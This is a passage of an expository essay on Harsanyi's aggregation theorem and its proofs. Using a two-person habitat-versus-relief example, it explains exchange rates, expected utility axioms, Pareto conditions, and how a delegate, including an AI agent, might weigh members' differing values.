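# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and a group's trade-offs between values

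## Exchange rates between values, lotteries and utility functions

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can get from its members' preferences to a preference or decision of its own. One of its best-known results, about groups that choose under uncertainty, comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he argued that if the members and the group all follow the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and the group never overrides its members when they agree, then the group must rank its options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Philosophers mostly know this aggregation theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. But it also bears on the more everyday question of how much of one thing a group should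 give up to get more of another when its members disagree about the right exchange rate.

The question becomes pressing when someone has to act for the group as its delegate, making choices or deals on its behalf. A delegate could be a trustee or a negotiator, and AI systems are starting to take on the role. According to *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of AI agents that negotiate with each other, a personal delegate has to keep track of its user's preferences, negotiate under uncertainty and honour its commitments, all without losing sight of the person it represents. This is hard even with one user, and when many users want different things, there is no single set of preferences for the delegate to follow.

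Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had AI agents represent people in discussions of AI policy. When the agents drafted policy statements in ordinary prose, they agreed at the earliest possible round every time. The researchers then had them divide a budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another, and the outcomes varied. In 5,947 of these deliberations, with simulated people as the clients, a client had more influence on the final budget if the client told the agent to write longer messages or if the agent happened to speak later. Neither is a good reason for a group to put more money into a priority such as privacy. If a group hasn't worked out how to trade its priorities against each other, the trade-offs will still be settled somehow, and factors like message length may well decide them.

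### What Ana and Ben would pay

Ana and Ben belong to a community that cares about wild habitat and relief from animal suffering. The community secures *h* units of habitat and *r* units of relief. Ana would give up 4 units of relief for 1 more unit of habitat, while Ben would give up a quarter of a unit of relief.

These numbers are exchange rates, the amount of one value that a person or group would give up for one more unit of another. The numeraire is the value in whose units the rates are stated. Here it is relief, so Ana's exchange rate for habitat is 4 and Ben's is 1/4. If habitat were the numeraire, Ana's rate for relief would be 1/4 and Ben's would be 4, but their preferences would be the same.

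A utility function puts the same information into one formula. Let Ana's be 4*h* + *r* and Ben's *h* + 4*r*. If Ana gains a unit of habitat and gives up *x* units of relief, her utility changes by 4 − *x*. Her exchange rate is 4 because the change is zero at *x* = 4. More generally, the rate is the utility added by a little more habitat divided by the utility added by the same amount of relief (for a smooth function *u*, the ratio of partial derivatives *u*ₕ/*u*ᵣ). For many people the rate would change as habitat grew scarce or plentiful, but Ana's and Ben's rates are constant, which keeps the arithmetic short.

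Now suppose outsiders offer the delegate one unit of habitat at various prices.

| Price, in units of relief | Change in Ana's utility | Change in Ben's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | +3.8 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 5 | −1 | −19 |

Ana and Ben would both accept the first offer and refuse the last. But at any exchange rate between 1/4 and 4, Ana wants the deal and Ben doesn't.

If the delegate takes turns, using Ana's rate for one deal and Ben's for the next, it can leave both of them worse off than if it had done nothing. Suppose it buys a unit of habitat for 3 units of relief, which Ana likes, and then sells the unit back for 1 unit of relief, which Ben likes. The community now has as much habitat as before but 2 fewer units of relief. To avoid this sort of loss, the delegate needs to apply one rate to both deals, and neither member's rate is obviously the right one.

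It also can't give Ana and Ben separate shares of habitat, because there is only one total, and it enters both of their functions. By contrast, *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the theorem with an example in which Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and each cares only about the fruit he or she gets.

So 4*h* + *r* describes how Ana ranks states of the world, not how well her own life is going. She may never visit the habitat. As Ord (2015) points out in *Moral Trade*, economists count moral preferences among a person's preferences, along with self-interested ones. In Ord's example, Victoria cares most about animals, while her friend Paul cares about global poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both consider the result an improvement,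 though each makes a small personal sacrifice, so a theory based only on their own comfort couldn't explain the deal.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

The offers in the table were certain. Real ones seldom are: the restored wetland may dry out, or the other party may not deliver. What the delegate really chooses between are lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 50% chance of 2 units of habitat and a 50% chance of nothing. (A sure outcome counts as a lottery with one entry.)

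The delegate can't work out how Ana ranks lotteries from her exchange rates alone. On her formula, 1 unit of habitat and 2 of relief are worth 6, and 2 units of each are worth 10. A coin flip between nothing and the second outcome averages 5, so getting the first outcome for sure is better. If the value of every outcome is squared, all sure outcomes keep their places in the ranking and Ana's exchange rate is still 4, but the sure outcome is now worth 36 and the coin flip averages 50. Both formulas fit everything Ana has told the delegate about sure trades, but they rank the sure outcome and the coin flip in opposite orders. To choose between the formulas, the delegate has to know what Ana thinks of gambles.

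Expected utility theory starts from exactly those preferences. It rests on four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, Ana prefers one or is indifferent. For example, she can rank a sure unit of habitat against a coin flip for 5 units of relief.
2. Transitivity: if she prefers a first lottery to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third. She prefers a unit of habitat to 3 units of relief, and 3 units of relief to 2, so she prefers the habitat to 2.
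3. Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second, and the second better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For Ana, a unit of habitat is as good as an 80% chance of a unit of both goods and a 20% chance of nothing.
4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Ana prefers a unit of habitat to a unit of relief, so she prefers a 50% chance of the habitat to a 50% chance of the relief, with nothing otherwise in both cases.

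People have disputed all four axioms. Completeness is least obvious in comparisons between unlike goods, which is where Ana and Ben need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it is fair to doubt that everyone has a ranking of these outcomes. A common reply, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that a rational person's ranking may have gaps, as long as the gaps could be filled without breaking the other axioms.

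The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who starts with *A* and prefers *B* to *A*, *C* to *B* and *A* to *C* will trade *A* for *B*, then *B* for *C*, then pay a little to trade *C* for *A*, and so end up with *A* again and less money. The delegate who alternated between Ana's and Ben's rates lost relief in much the same way.

Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose someone won't accept any risk, however small, to the last population of a species for any amount of relief. For this person, no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one, so there is no finite exchange rate between the species' survival and relief. Many people similarly say they would never risk death for $10. The reply in *Decision Theory* is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries some small chance of death. That seems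 right about crossing streets, but it's less clear whether it would persuade someone who refuses on principle to risk extinction.

The most famous counterexample is to independence, and the economist Maurice Allais introduced it in 1953. One version has a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the 33 tickets in the second. No utility function fits both preferences, because the first implies that 0.34*u*(2400) is greater than 0.33*u*(2500) + 0.01*u*(0), and the second implies that it is smaller. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets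 pay the same under both options, so by independence they shouldn't matter.

Decision theorists still disagree about whether these people are making a mistake. Either way, a delegate that tries to infer its members' utilities from their choices will find that no utility function fits some members' choices. We assume that Ana and Ben satisfy all four axioms.

### What the utility numbers mean

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has a higher expected *u*. A lottery's expected *u* is the sum of each outcome's number times that outcome's probability. Such a function is called a von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility function.

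Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how to build a utility function from gambles over fruit, and the same steps work for Ana. The bottom endpoint is no habitat and no relief, with utility 0, and the top is one unit of each, with utility 1. We then ask Ana what chance of the top, with the bottom otherwise, would be as good as a unit of habitat alone. She says 80%, so a unit of habitat gets utility 0.8. She says 20% for a unit of relief alone, so that gets 0.2.

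Now Ana faces a coin flip between the habitat and the relief. By independence, she can swap each prize for the gamble she finds equally good. The coin flip then becomes a gamble on the two endpoints, with a 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 chance of the top one. So its utility is 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. This averaging follows from the ordinary rules for combining probabilities once she is willing to swap equally good prizes, so it requires no extra assumption about her psychology.

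On this scale Ana's function is 0.8*h* + 0.2*r*. Multiplying it by 5 gives the earlier formula, 4*h* + *r*, which predicts the same choices. Different endpoints would have given different numbers, but any two vNM functions for the same preferences differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant. Squaring the function is no longer allowed, because it would change which gambles Ana is predicted to prefer.

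Utility scales are a bit like temperature scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different arbitrary zeros and different degree sizes, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. On every utility scale that fits Ana's preferences, a unit of habitat adds four times as much utility as a unit of relief. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives such comparisons a meaning in terms of choice. Ana gains more from moving from *A* to *A*′ than from *B* to *B*′ exactly when she prefers a coin flip between *A*′ and *B* to a coin flip between *B*′ and *A*.

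### Why Ana's numbers and Ben's don't add

All of that holds within one person but not between two people, as the offer of one unit of habitat for 2 units of relief shows.

Under the formulas 4*h* + *r* and *h* + 4*r*, Ana gains 2 and Ben loses 7. The total is −5, so a delegate that added them up would refuse. But 40*h* + 10*r* is an equally good vNM function for Ana, because it ranks every lottery the same way and keeps her exchange rate at 4. On that scale she gains 20, Ben still loses 7, and the total is +13, so the delegate would accept even though neither person's preferences have changed.

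The added constant doesn't change anyone's gain or loss. If 1,000 is added to Ben's function, his utility is 1,000 higher both with and without the deal, so he still loses 7. As Harsanyi says, adding utilities requires everyone's to be in the same units, but not to have comparable zero points. The problem comes entirely from the multiple, which changes the units. Greaves concludes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the sum of separately constructed vNM utilities isn't well defined until something further fixes how their scales relate.

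The coefficients in the original formulas add up to 5 for both Ana and Ben only because of the units chosen, so the equal sums don't show that the formulas were already fair. If habitat is measured in units half the size, the same two functions become 2*h* + *r* and 0.5*h* + 4*r*, with coefficients that add up to 3 and 4.5.

More data about Ana's and Ben's choices wouldn't help us compare their utilities either. *Decision Theory* describes two people who rank every option and every lottery identically, although the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other. We couldn't tell them apart by their choices between lotteries. Harsanyi thought that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when someone with a spare concert ticket wonders which friend would enjoy it most, and that these comparisons can be wrong but are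 still meaningful. But the person with the ticket relies on more than the friends' rankings of lotteries, and so would a delegate that added Ana's utility to Ben's.

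## The theorem: what it states and why it is true

A delegate can't simply add Ana's utility to Ben's, because the two scales are arbitrary. Harsanyi instead started by assuming that the group has its own preferences over lotteries, and that these satisfy the same four axioms as the members' preferences. The group then also has a vNM utility function, *g*. If the group never goes against its members when they agree, *g* must be a weighted sum of their utility functions. This holds whatever scales we use for the members. If we multiply Ana's function by 10, her weight falls to a tenth of what it was, and *g* stays the same.

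### Four conditions and what they imply about the weights

How much we can conclude about the weights depends on how strictly the group respects agreement among its members. The economist John Weymark worked through the possibilities in 1991, and Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses them into a single theorem. There are *n* members with vNM functions *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, and a group with vNM function *g*. In every version,

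*g* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*,

where the *w*s are the weights and *c* is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

| Condition | What follows for the weights |
| --- | --- |
| Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group | Some set of weights fits, but the weights may be positive, zero or negative |
| Weak preference: if every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group | The weights can all be zero or more |
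| Pareto indifference plus strong Pareto: if every member finds one lottery at least as good and some member finds it better, the group prefers it | The weights can all be positive |
| Independent prospects, added to any of the above: for each member there are two lotteries that this member ranks and everyone else is indifferent between | The weights are unique, apart from a common multiple |

The theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016) point out that it doesn't extend well to people who each form their own.

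Pareto indifference is a very weak condition. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives the example of a group whose utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities, so every weight is −1. This group wants the opposite of whatever its members all want, but it satisfies Pareto indifference because it is indifferent whenever they all are. Pareto weak preference rules this group out.

Strong Pareto isn't enough either. Suppose Ana wants as many wolves as possible, Ben wants as few as possible, and the group cares only about footpaths, which neither of them has a view on. Any change in wolf numbers that pleases Ana upsets Ben, so strong Pareto never applies and the group can't violate it. But the group's utility depends on footpaths, and no weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities does, because theirs depend only on wolf numbers. This is a version of a counterexample in De Meyer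 and Mongin's *A note on affine aggregation* (1995). Pareto indifference rules it out, because Ana and Ben are indifferent between outcomes that differ only in footpaths and the group isn't. De Meyer and Mongin also prove that strong Pareto is enough if there is at least one pair of lotteries where every member strictly prefers the same one. The habitat example has such a pair, because Ana and Ben both prefer more of both goods to less.

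Ana and Ben also have independent prospects. Ana's function is 4*h* + *r* and Ben's is *h* + 4*r*, so Ben is indifferent between 4 units of habitat and 1 unit of relief, while Ana gets 16 from the habitat and 1 from the relief. If the group receives the habitat instead of the relief, *g* therefore changes by 15 times Ana's weight. We can find Ben's weight in the same way by comparing 4 units of relief with 1 unit of habitat, since Ana is indifferent between them. Doubling the scale of *g* doubles both weights, so only their ratio matters.

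If Ana and Ben had the same utility function, the weights wouldn't be unique. Weights of 1 and 1 would give the same *g* as 2 and 0, or 3 and −1. This is why the second and third rows of the table describe what the weights can be.

### Why the utilities add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the addition with a pair of coin flips. Suppose that Ana and Ben can each end up with a high or a low utility. In the first flip, heads gives both of them the high one and tails gives both the low one. In the second, heads gives Ana the high one and Ben the low one, and tails does the reverse. Ana has a 50% chance of the high utility in both flips, and so does Ben. They are both indifferent, so by Pareto indifference the group is too. With Ana's utility written first, this means that

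½*g*(high, high) + ½*g*(low, low) = ½*g*(high, low) + ½*g*(low, high).

Multiplying by 2 and rearranging gives

*g*(high, high) − *g*(low, high) = *g*(high, low) − *g*(low, low).

The two sides are the value to the group of raising Ana's utility when Ben's is high (left) and when Ben's is low (right). Since they are equal, Ana's gain counts the same however Ben is doing, and the group's utility is the sum of a part that depends only on Ana and a part that depends only on Ben. A group that cares about inequality will want to resist this step, which is where the objections to group expected utility start.

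Ana's part also has to be a fixed multiple of her own utility function, and that multiple is her weight. When Ben is unaffected, the group has to rank gambles as Ana does, so its utility function can differ from hers only by a positive multiple and an added constant.

### A group that takes the lower utility as its own

A group made up of Ana and Ben fails the conditions if it always takes the lower of their two utilities as its own. Outcome A gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 0, outcome B gives Ana 0 and Ben 1, and outcome C gives them 0.4 each. The group's utility is then 0 for A and B, and 0.4 for C.

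Suppose everyone is now offered a choice between C and a coin flip between A and B. The flip has an expected utility of 0.5 for both Ana and Ben, so both prefer it to C. But it is worth 0 to the group, because one of them will get nothing whichever way the coin lands. The group therefore picks C, even though every member prefers the flip.

Some weights do fit this group, because *g* = 2 − 2*u*(Ana) − 2*u*(Ben) on all three outcomes. For A, that is 2 − 2 − 0 = 0, and for C it is 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4. So far, we couldn't tell this group apart from one that is hostile to both its members. With only these three outcomes, no two different lotteries leave both Ana and Ben indifferent, so the group can't violate Pareto indifference. It does violate weak preference, which is why the weights are negative.

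With a fourth outcome, D, even negative weights no longer work. D gives Ana and Ben 0.5 each, so both are indifferent between D and the coin flip. But the group values D at 0.5 and the flip at 0, which violates Pareto indifference. The first three outcomes had already fixed the weights at −2 and the constant at 2, which would make D worth 0 to the group.

The group could try to fix its rule by working out each member's expected utility first and then taking the lower one. It would then evaluate the flip ex ante, before the coin lands, rather than ex post. The flip is now worth 0.5, so the group agrees with its members, but it violates the independence axiom. The group is indifferent between A and B, which are both worth 0, so independence requires it to stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with B. But A mixed with B is the coin flip, worth 0.5, and B mixed with B is B, worth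 0.

### The proof for finitely many outcomes

Hänni proves the theorem in a few lines of linear algebra. The first part uses only Pareto indifference. The group that takes the lower utility is an example of what goes wrong without that condition.

1. Write each utility function as a vector, with one entry per outcome. For outcomes A to D, Ana's vector is (1, 0, 0.4, 0.5), Ben's is (0, 1, 0.4, 0.5) and the group's is (0, 0, 0.4, 0.5). A lottery is also a vector, with a probability for each outcome. To get the expected utility, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results (this is their dot product).

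2. Moving from one lottery to another shifts probability between outcomes. The entries of a shift add up to zero, because some outcomes lose whatever probability the others gain. A member is indifferent to a shift if its dot product with the member's vector is zero. For example, the shift from D to the coin flip is (½, ½, 0, −1). For Ana this comes to ½ − ½ = 0.

3. Take all the vectors that we can build by adding multiples of the members' vectors and of the constant vector (1, 1, 1, 1). This collection is their span, and the theorem is true if *g* lies in it. Whether or not it does, we can split *g* into a part *s* inside the span and a remainder *z* at right angles to everything in the span, much as we can describe a lamp's position by a point on the floor and a height above it.

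4. Since *z* is at right angles to the constant vector, its entries add up to zero, so it is a shift of probability. Since *z* is at right angles to each member's vector, every member is indifferent to this shift. Now start from the lottery that gives all the outcomes equal chances, and add a multiple of *z* small enough to keep every probability above zero. The result is a new lottery that all the members find exactly as good as the old one.

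5. By Pareto indifference, the group is indifferent too, so the dot product of *z* and *g* is zero. But *g* is *s* + *z*, and the dot product of *z* and *s* is zero, so what is left is the dot product of *z* with itself. That is the sum of the squares of its entries, which is zero only if every entry is zero. So there is no remainder, and *g* is a weighted sum of the members' vectors plus a constant.

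For the group that takes the lower utility, the remainder is (−1/6, −1/6, 0, 1/3), which shifts probability from the coin flip to D. Adding half of this remainder to equal chances gives the four outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/6, 1/4 and 5/12. Ana's and Ben's expected utilities stay at 0.475, but the group's rises from 0.225 to about 0.308, so the group violates Pareto indifference on these two lotteries.

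#### Getting the signs

To get non-negative weights, we assume weak preference and consider only the vectors we can build from the members' vectors with weights of zero or more, plus any constant. These vectors form a cone, which means that adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another vector in the set.

Suppose *g* is outside the cone. Then we can put a hyperplane (a flat plane generalized to any number of dimensions) through the origin, with *g* strictly on one side and every point of the cone either on the other side or on the hyperplane itself. This means there is a vector *v* whose dot product with *g* is negative and whose dot product with everything in the cone is zero or more.

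The constant vector and its negative are both in the cone, so the product of *v* with the constant vector must be zero. That makes *v* a shift of probability. The members' vectors are also in the cone, so no member loses from the shift. But the group does lose, because the product of *v* and *g* is negative. This violates weak preference, so *g* must be in the cone. When the group that takes the lower utility faces only A, B and C, one such *v* is (½, ½, −1), the shift from C to the coin flip. Ana and Ben each gain 0.1 from this shift, while the group loses 0.4.

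Strong Pareto lets us choose weights that are all positive. If every set of non-negative weights that fits *g* gave Ana a weight of zero, a similar separation would produce a shift that Ana gains from, that nobody loses from, and that the group doesn't prefer, which strong Pareto forbids. So at least one set that fits *g* gives Ana a positive weight, and the same holds for every other member. The average of these sets still fits *g* and gives everyone a positive weight.

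Assuming finitely many outcomes makes the proof easier to follow but isn't necessary. De Meyer and Mongin apply the separation to lists of utilities instead, with one number for each member and one for the group, so each list has *n* + 1 entries however many outcomes there are. Mixing two lotteries mixes their lists in the same proportion, so the possible lists form a convex set, which is almost all the separation requires.

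### Harsanyi's proof and its repair

Harsanyi's own proof had a gap. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call it faulty, and d'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that he relied on independent prospects without stating this condition. The condition fails whenever two members have the same preferences, so his proof didn't cover many ordinary groups.

According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 showed that the theorem doesn't need independent prospects. Border's *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* (1985) then gave a short proof that uses a separating hyperplane. Peter Hammond gave another simple proof in 1992, which inspired Hänni's.

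The signs of the weights took longer to settle. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi suggested strong Pareto in a footnote in 1955. De Meyer and Mongin credit Peter Fishburn with proving in 1984 that the Pareto condition for weak preference gives non-negative weights. Weymark then analysed strong Pareto for lotteries over finitely many outcomes, and De Meyer and Mongin removed that restriction. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, list thirteen extensions and variations of the theorem from 1979 to 2005.

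The mathematics is no longer in doubt. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) reports that even the economist Amartya Sen, one of the theorem's main critics, accepts it as formally valid. He objects to the utilitarian meaning that Harsanyi gave it.

#### The impartial observer

People sometimes confuse the aggregation theorem with Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem, which he first published in 1953 and included again in the 1955 paper. In the impartial observer theorem, one person chooses between social situations as if they had an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. In a passage quoted in the online essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi concludes that this person, if rational, would rank situations by the average of everyone's utilities. The average weights everyone equally because the chances are equal. The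 observer has to compare being Ana in one situation with being Ben in another, which the aggregation theorem doesn't require. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, reports that Harsanyi thought the aggregation theorem reveals less about the nature of morality, but that its philosophical assumptions are much weaker and "almost trivial".

### Groups that nearly respect unanimity

A real group might sometimes go against its members' unanimous preferences when it thinks the difference is small. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2026) bounds how far such a group's utility *g* can be from a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose that whenever every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group's utility for the first is at most ε below its utility for the second. Then some weighted sum with non-negative weights, plus a constant, stays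 within ε/2 of *g* on every lottery. Conversely, any group whose utility stays that close to such a sum meets the condition. With finitely many outcomes, if ε is the size of the group's worst violation, every such sum differs from *g* by at least ε/2 on some lottery.

For example, let a group's utility be 70% the average of Ana's and Ben's utilities and 30% the lower of the two. We keep outcomes A, B and C and add an outcome N that gives Ana and Ben each a utility of 0.

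| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Group | 0.35 × Ana + 0.35 × Ben + 0.06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

The group's worst violation involves C and a lottery with a 40% chance of A, a 40% chance of B and a 20% chance of N. Ana and Ben each get an expected 0.4 either way, so they are indifferent. The group gets 0.40 from C and 0.28 from the lottery, a difference of 0.12. The closest weighted sum, shown in the last column, is off by 0.06 on every outcome, exactly half the violation.

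Whether 0.06 is large depends on the range of *g*, which here runs from 0 to 0.4. The bound is uninformative once ε is as large as that range, as it is for the group that goes only by the lower utility and faces only A, B and C. That group's worst violation is 0.4, the full range of its utility, and the closest weighted sum gives both members a weight of zero and values every outcome at 0.2.

The bound also applies to utilities, not to exchange rates. The gap between *g* and the weighted sum can be small everywhere but still rise and fall steeply as the amount of habitat changes. Over a small trade, the group's exchange rate for habitat might then be very different from the weighted sum's. A small ε therefore gives little assurance to a delegate that mostly makes small deals.

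### When the members change their minds

The theorem applies to one profile (a list of the members' preferences) at a time. It doesn't determine how the group should respond if those preferences change.

Suppose the group's weights are 1 and 1, so that its function is (4*h* + *r*) + (*h* + 4*r*) = 5*h* + 5*r* and its exchange rate for habitat is 1. Then Ana comes to care less about habitat, and her exchange rate drops from 4 to 2. Her new function is 2*h* + *r*, and Ben's stays the same. If the group now uses weights of 10 and 1, its function is 21*h* + 14*r* and its exchange rate is 1.5. The group will therefore give up more *r* for each unit of habitat than before, even though Ana's rate has halved. It satisfies every condition of the theorem both before and after this seemingly perverse shift, because nothing in the theorem connects the old weights to the new ones.

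This was one of Sen's complaints. He argued that an axiomatic case for utilitarianism needs weights that don't depend on the utility functions they multiply. Mongin responds with a multi-profile version of the theorem. It concerns a rule that assigns a group ranking to every possible list of vNM utility functions, and it adds a premise that links the lists to each other. If each member's utility for *x* is the same in two lists, and so is each member's utility for *y*, then the group must rank *x* and *y* the same way in both. (This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is unrelated to the independence axiom for lotteries.)

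Together with Pareto indifference, the new premise implies that the group's ranking of two options depends only on the members' utility numbers for them. If the members get 3 and 1 from one option and 2 and 2 from another, the group's ranking of the two must be the same whatever the options are and whichever utility functions produced the numbers. So the rule amounts to a ranking of lists of numbers. If the group's rankings always satisfy the expected utility axioms, so does this ranking, and from this Mongin derives a single set of weights for all profiles, unique up to a common multiple. The result needs at least three outcomes. Strong Pareto again makes the weights positive, and they are equal if swapping the members' utility functions never changes the group's ranking.

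But the new premise compares utility numbers across profiles, so the numbers must carry information beyond the preferences they represent. Mongin proves that we can't avoid this by requiring the group's ranking to stay the same however we rescale each member's function separately. Under that requirement, the new premise and strong Pareto allow only dictatorship, in which the group always follows one particular member's strict preferences.

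The same difficulty arises when Ana changes her mind. Suppose the group keeps its weights at 1 and 1, as the multi-profile theorem requires. Writing her new function as 2*h* + *r* makes the total 3*h* + 5*r* and lowers the group's exchange rate from 1 to 0.6. Writing it as 20*h* + 10*r* makes the total 21*h* + 14*r* and raises the rate from 1 to 1.5. Both functions represent her new preferences equally well, so even with fixed weights the group can end up with almost any rate between Ben's 1/4 and Ana's 2.

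## The Pareto condition

In the proof, the members' utilities add up because the group respects their agreement about gambles, such as coin flips. Respecting only their agreement about sure outcomes wouldn't be enough. Critics of the Pareto condition doubt that a group should respect agreement about gambles, especially if the members have different beliefs. Few of them object to respecting agreement about sure outcomes.

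### Before and after the coin lands

Suppose Ana and Ben's community can either take one unit of habitat and one unit of relief for certain, or toss a coin for three units of habitat (heads) or three units of relief (tails). The sure option has a utility of 5 for each of them. Heads has a utility of 12 for Ana and 3 for Ben, and tails reverses these values. The coin toss therefore has an expected utility of 7.5 for each, so both prefer it.

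Ana and Ben agree only until the coin lands. If it lands heads, Ben would rather have had the sure option, and if it lands tails, Ana would. Ex post Pareto requires the group to follow its members' preferences only when they agree about outcomes, so it doesn't apply here. Ex ante Pareto requires the group to follow them when they agree about lotteries, so under that condition the group has to toss the coin. Mongin and Pivato point out that ex ante Pareto includes ex post Pareto, because a sure outcome is also a lottery.

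If a group maximises expected utility but respects only ex post agreement, its utility can be any increasing function of its members' utilities. It could be the sum of their square roots, which gives more weight to whoever has less. Mongin and Pivato compare two gambles. In the first, a coin decides which of two people gets a utility of 9 and which gets 81. In the second, the utilities are 25 and 64. Each person expects 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But however the coin lands, the square roots add up to 12 in the first and 13 in the second, so the group picks the second.

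In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) therefore describes Harsanyi's result as an impossibility theorem for egalitarians. A group that maximises expected utility and respects ex ante agreement can't be even slightly averse to inequality in its members' vNM utilities.

The main argument for the ex ante version is that a group that overrides Ana and Ben here isn't acting on behalf of either of them. Tossing the coin is the only choice a delegate could defend to either of them as the best it could do for them with the information it had.

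A second argument is that it's hard to say what counts as an outcome. Three units of habitat can look like an outcome, but they look like a lottery once we consider whether the habitat will survive the next drought. Mongin and Pivato describe a case, due to Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, in which an evaluator who goes by ex post agreement keeps switching between the same two options as she describes the outcomes in more detail. The ex ante principle gives a definite answer in that case.

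### Deciding as one would with full information

In 2009, the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties, although this meant more early deaths. It judged that the expected harms of screening for each woman were slightly greater than the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* that this kind of reasoning can go wrong, and they use a simpler case to show why.

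Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She has two medicines and can give only the same one to both children. The first leaves each child with a considerable impairment. The second leaves one child with perfect sight and the other with a severe impairment, and each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight.

| | Adam if state 1 | Bill if state 1 | Adam if state 2 | Bill if state 2 | Expected utility for each |
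| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First medicine | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second medicine | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

Ex ante Pareto favours the second medicine. If each child had a guardian who cared only about that child and knew no more than Teresa does, both guardians would ask for the second medicine. But a guardian would be better if they knew how things would turn out. In state 1 Bill's fully informed guardian would ask for the first medicine, and in state 2 Adam's would.

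Teresa can choose without knowing which guardian would object. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she cares about inequality, so if she knew which child would do badly, she would choose 0.8 for both over 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. She would then choose the first medicine in both state 1 and state 2. They argue that since she already knows this, she should choose that medicine now. Their principle is that if you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, you should rank them that way before you know the state.

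The principle is hard to reject, and it is weaker than the full theory of expected utility. It also doesn't rank many pairs of gambles. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would prefer the second medicine in state 1 and the first in state 2, so the principle wouldn't determine which one she should choose.

But the principle conflicts with ex ante Pareto only because Teresa is an egalitarian. If she simply added up utilities, she would compare 1.65 with 1.6 and choose the second medicine in both states, so the principle would support the gamble that the guardians want. The argument therefore gives egalitarians a good reason to reject ex ante Pareto, but it shouldn't persuade someone who would accept the unequal outcome under certainty.

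A defender of ex ante Pareto can also appeal to autonomy. If Adam and Bill were adults who knew the odds and wanted the gamble, it would seem high-handed of Teresa to refuse. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that it isn't clear that deferring to people's poorly informed preferences promotes their autonomy. They add that autonomy covers only the choices a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa.

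They make an exception, though, for a decision-maker whom each person has charged with looking after his expected interests. Such an agent may well have good reason to do what both people want. They think the Task Force was only partly in this position, because public officials also have a duty to distribute health fairly.

A delegate for Ana and Ben fits the exception much better than the Task Force does. It has no resources of its own to distribute, and it acts because they asked it to. The egalitarian worry is also weaker, because their utilities describe what they value, not how well their lives are going. If the coin lands on relief, Ana gets less of what she cares about, but she may be no worse off than Ben. So if everyone agrees on the odds, I expect a delegate to need special instructions before turning down a gamble that all its members want.

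### When the members disagree about the facts

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities, as the theorem assumes. Such agreement is harder to reach about the weather than about a fair coin. Suppose outsiders offer the community a deal whose terms depend on whether next spring is wet or dry.

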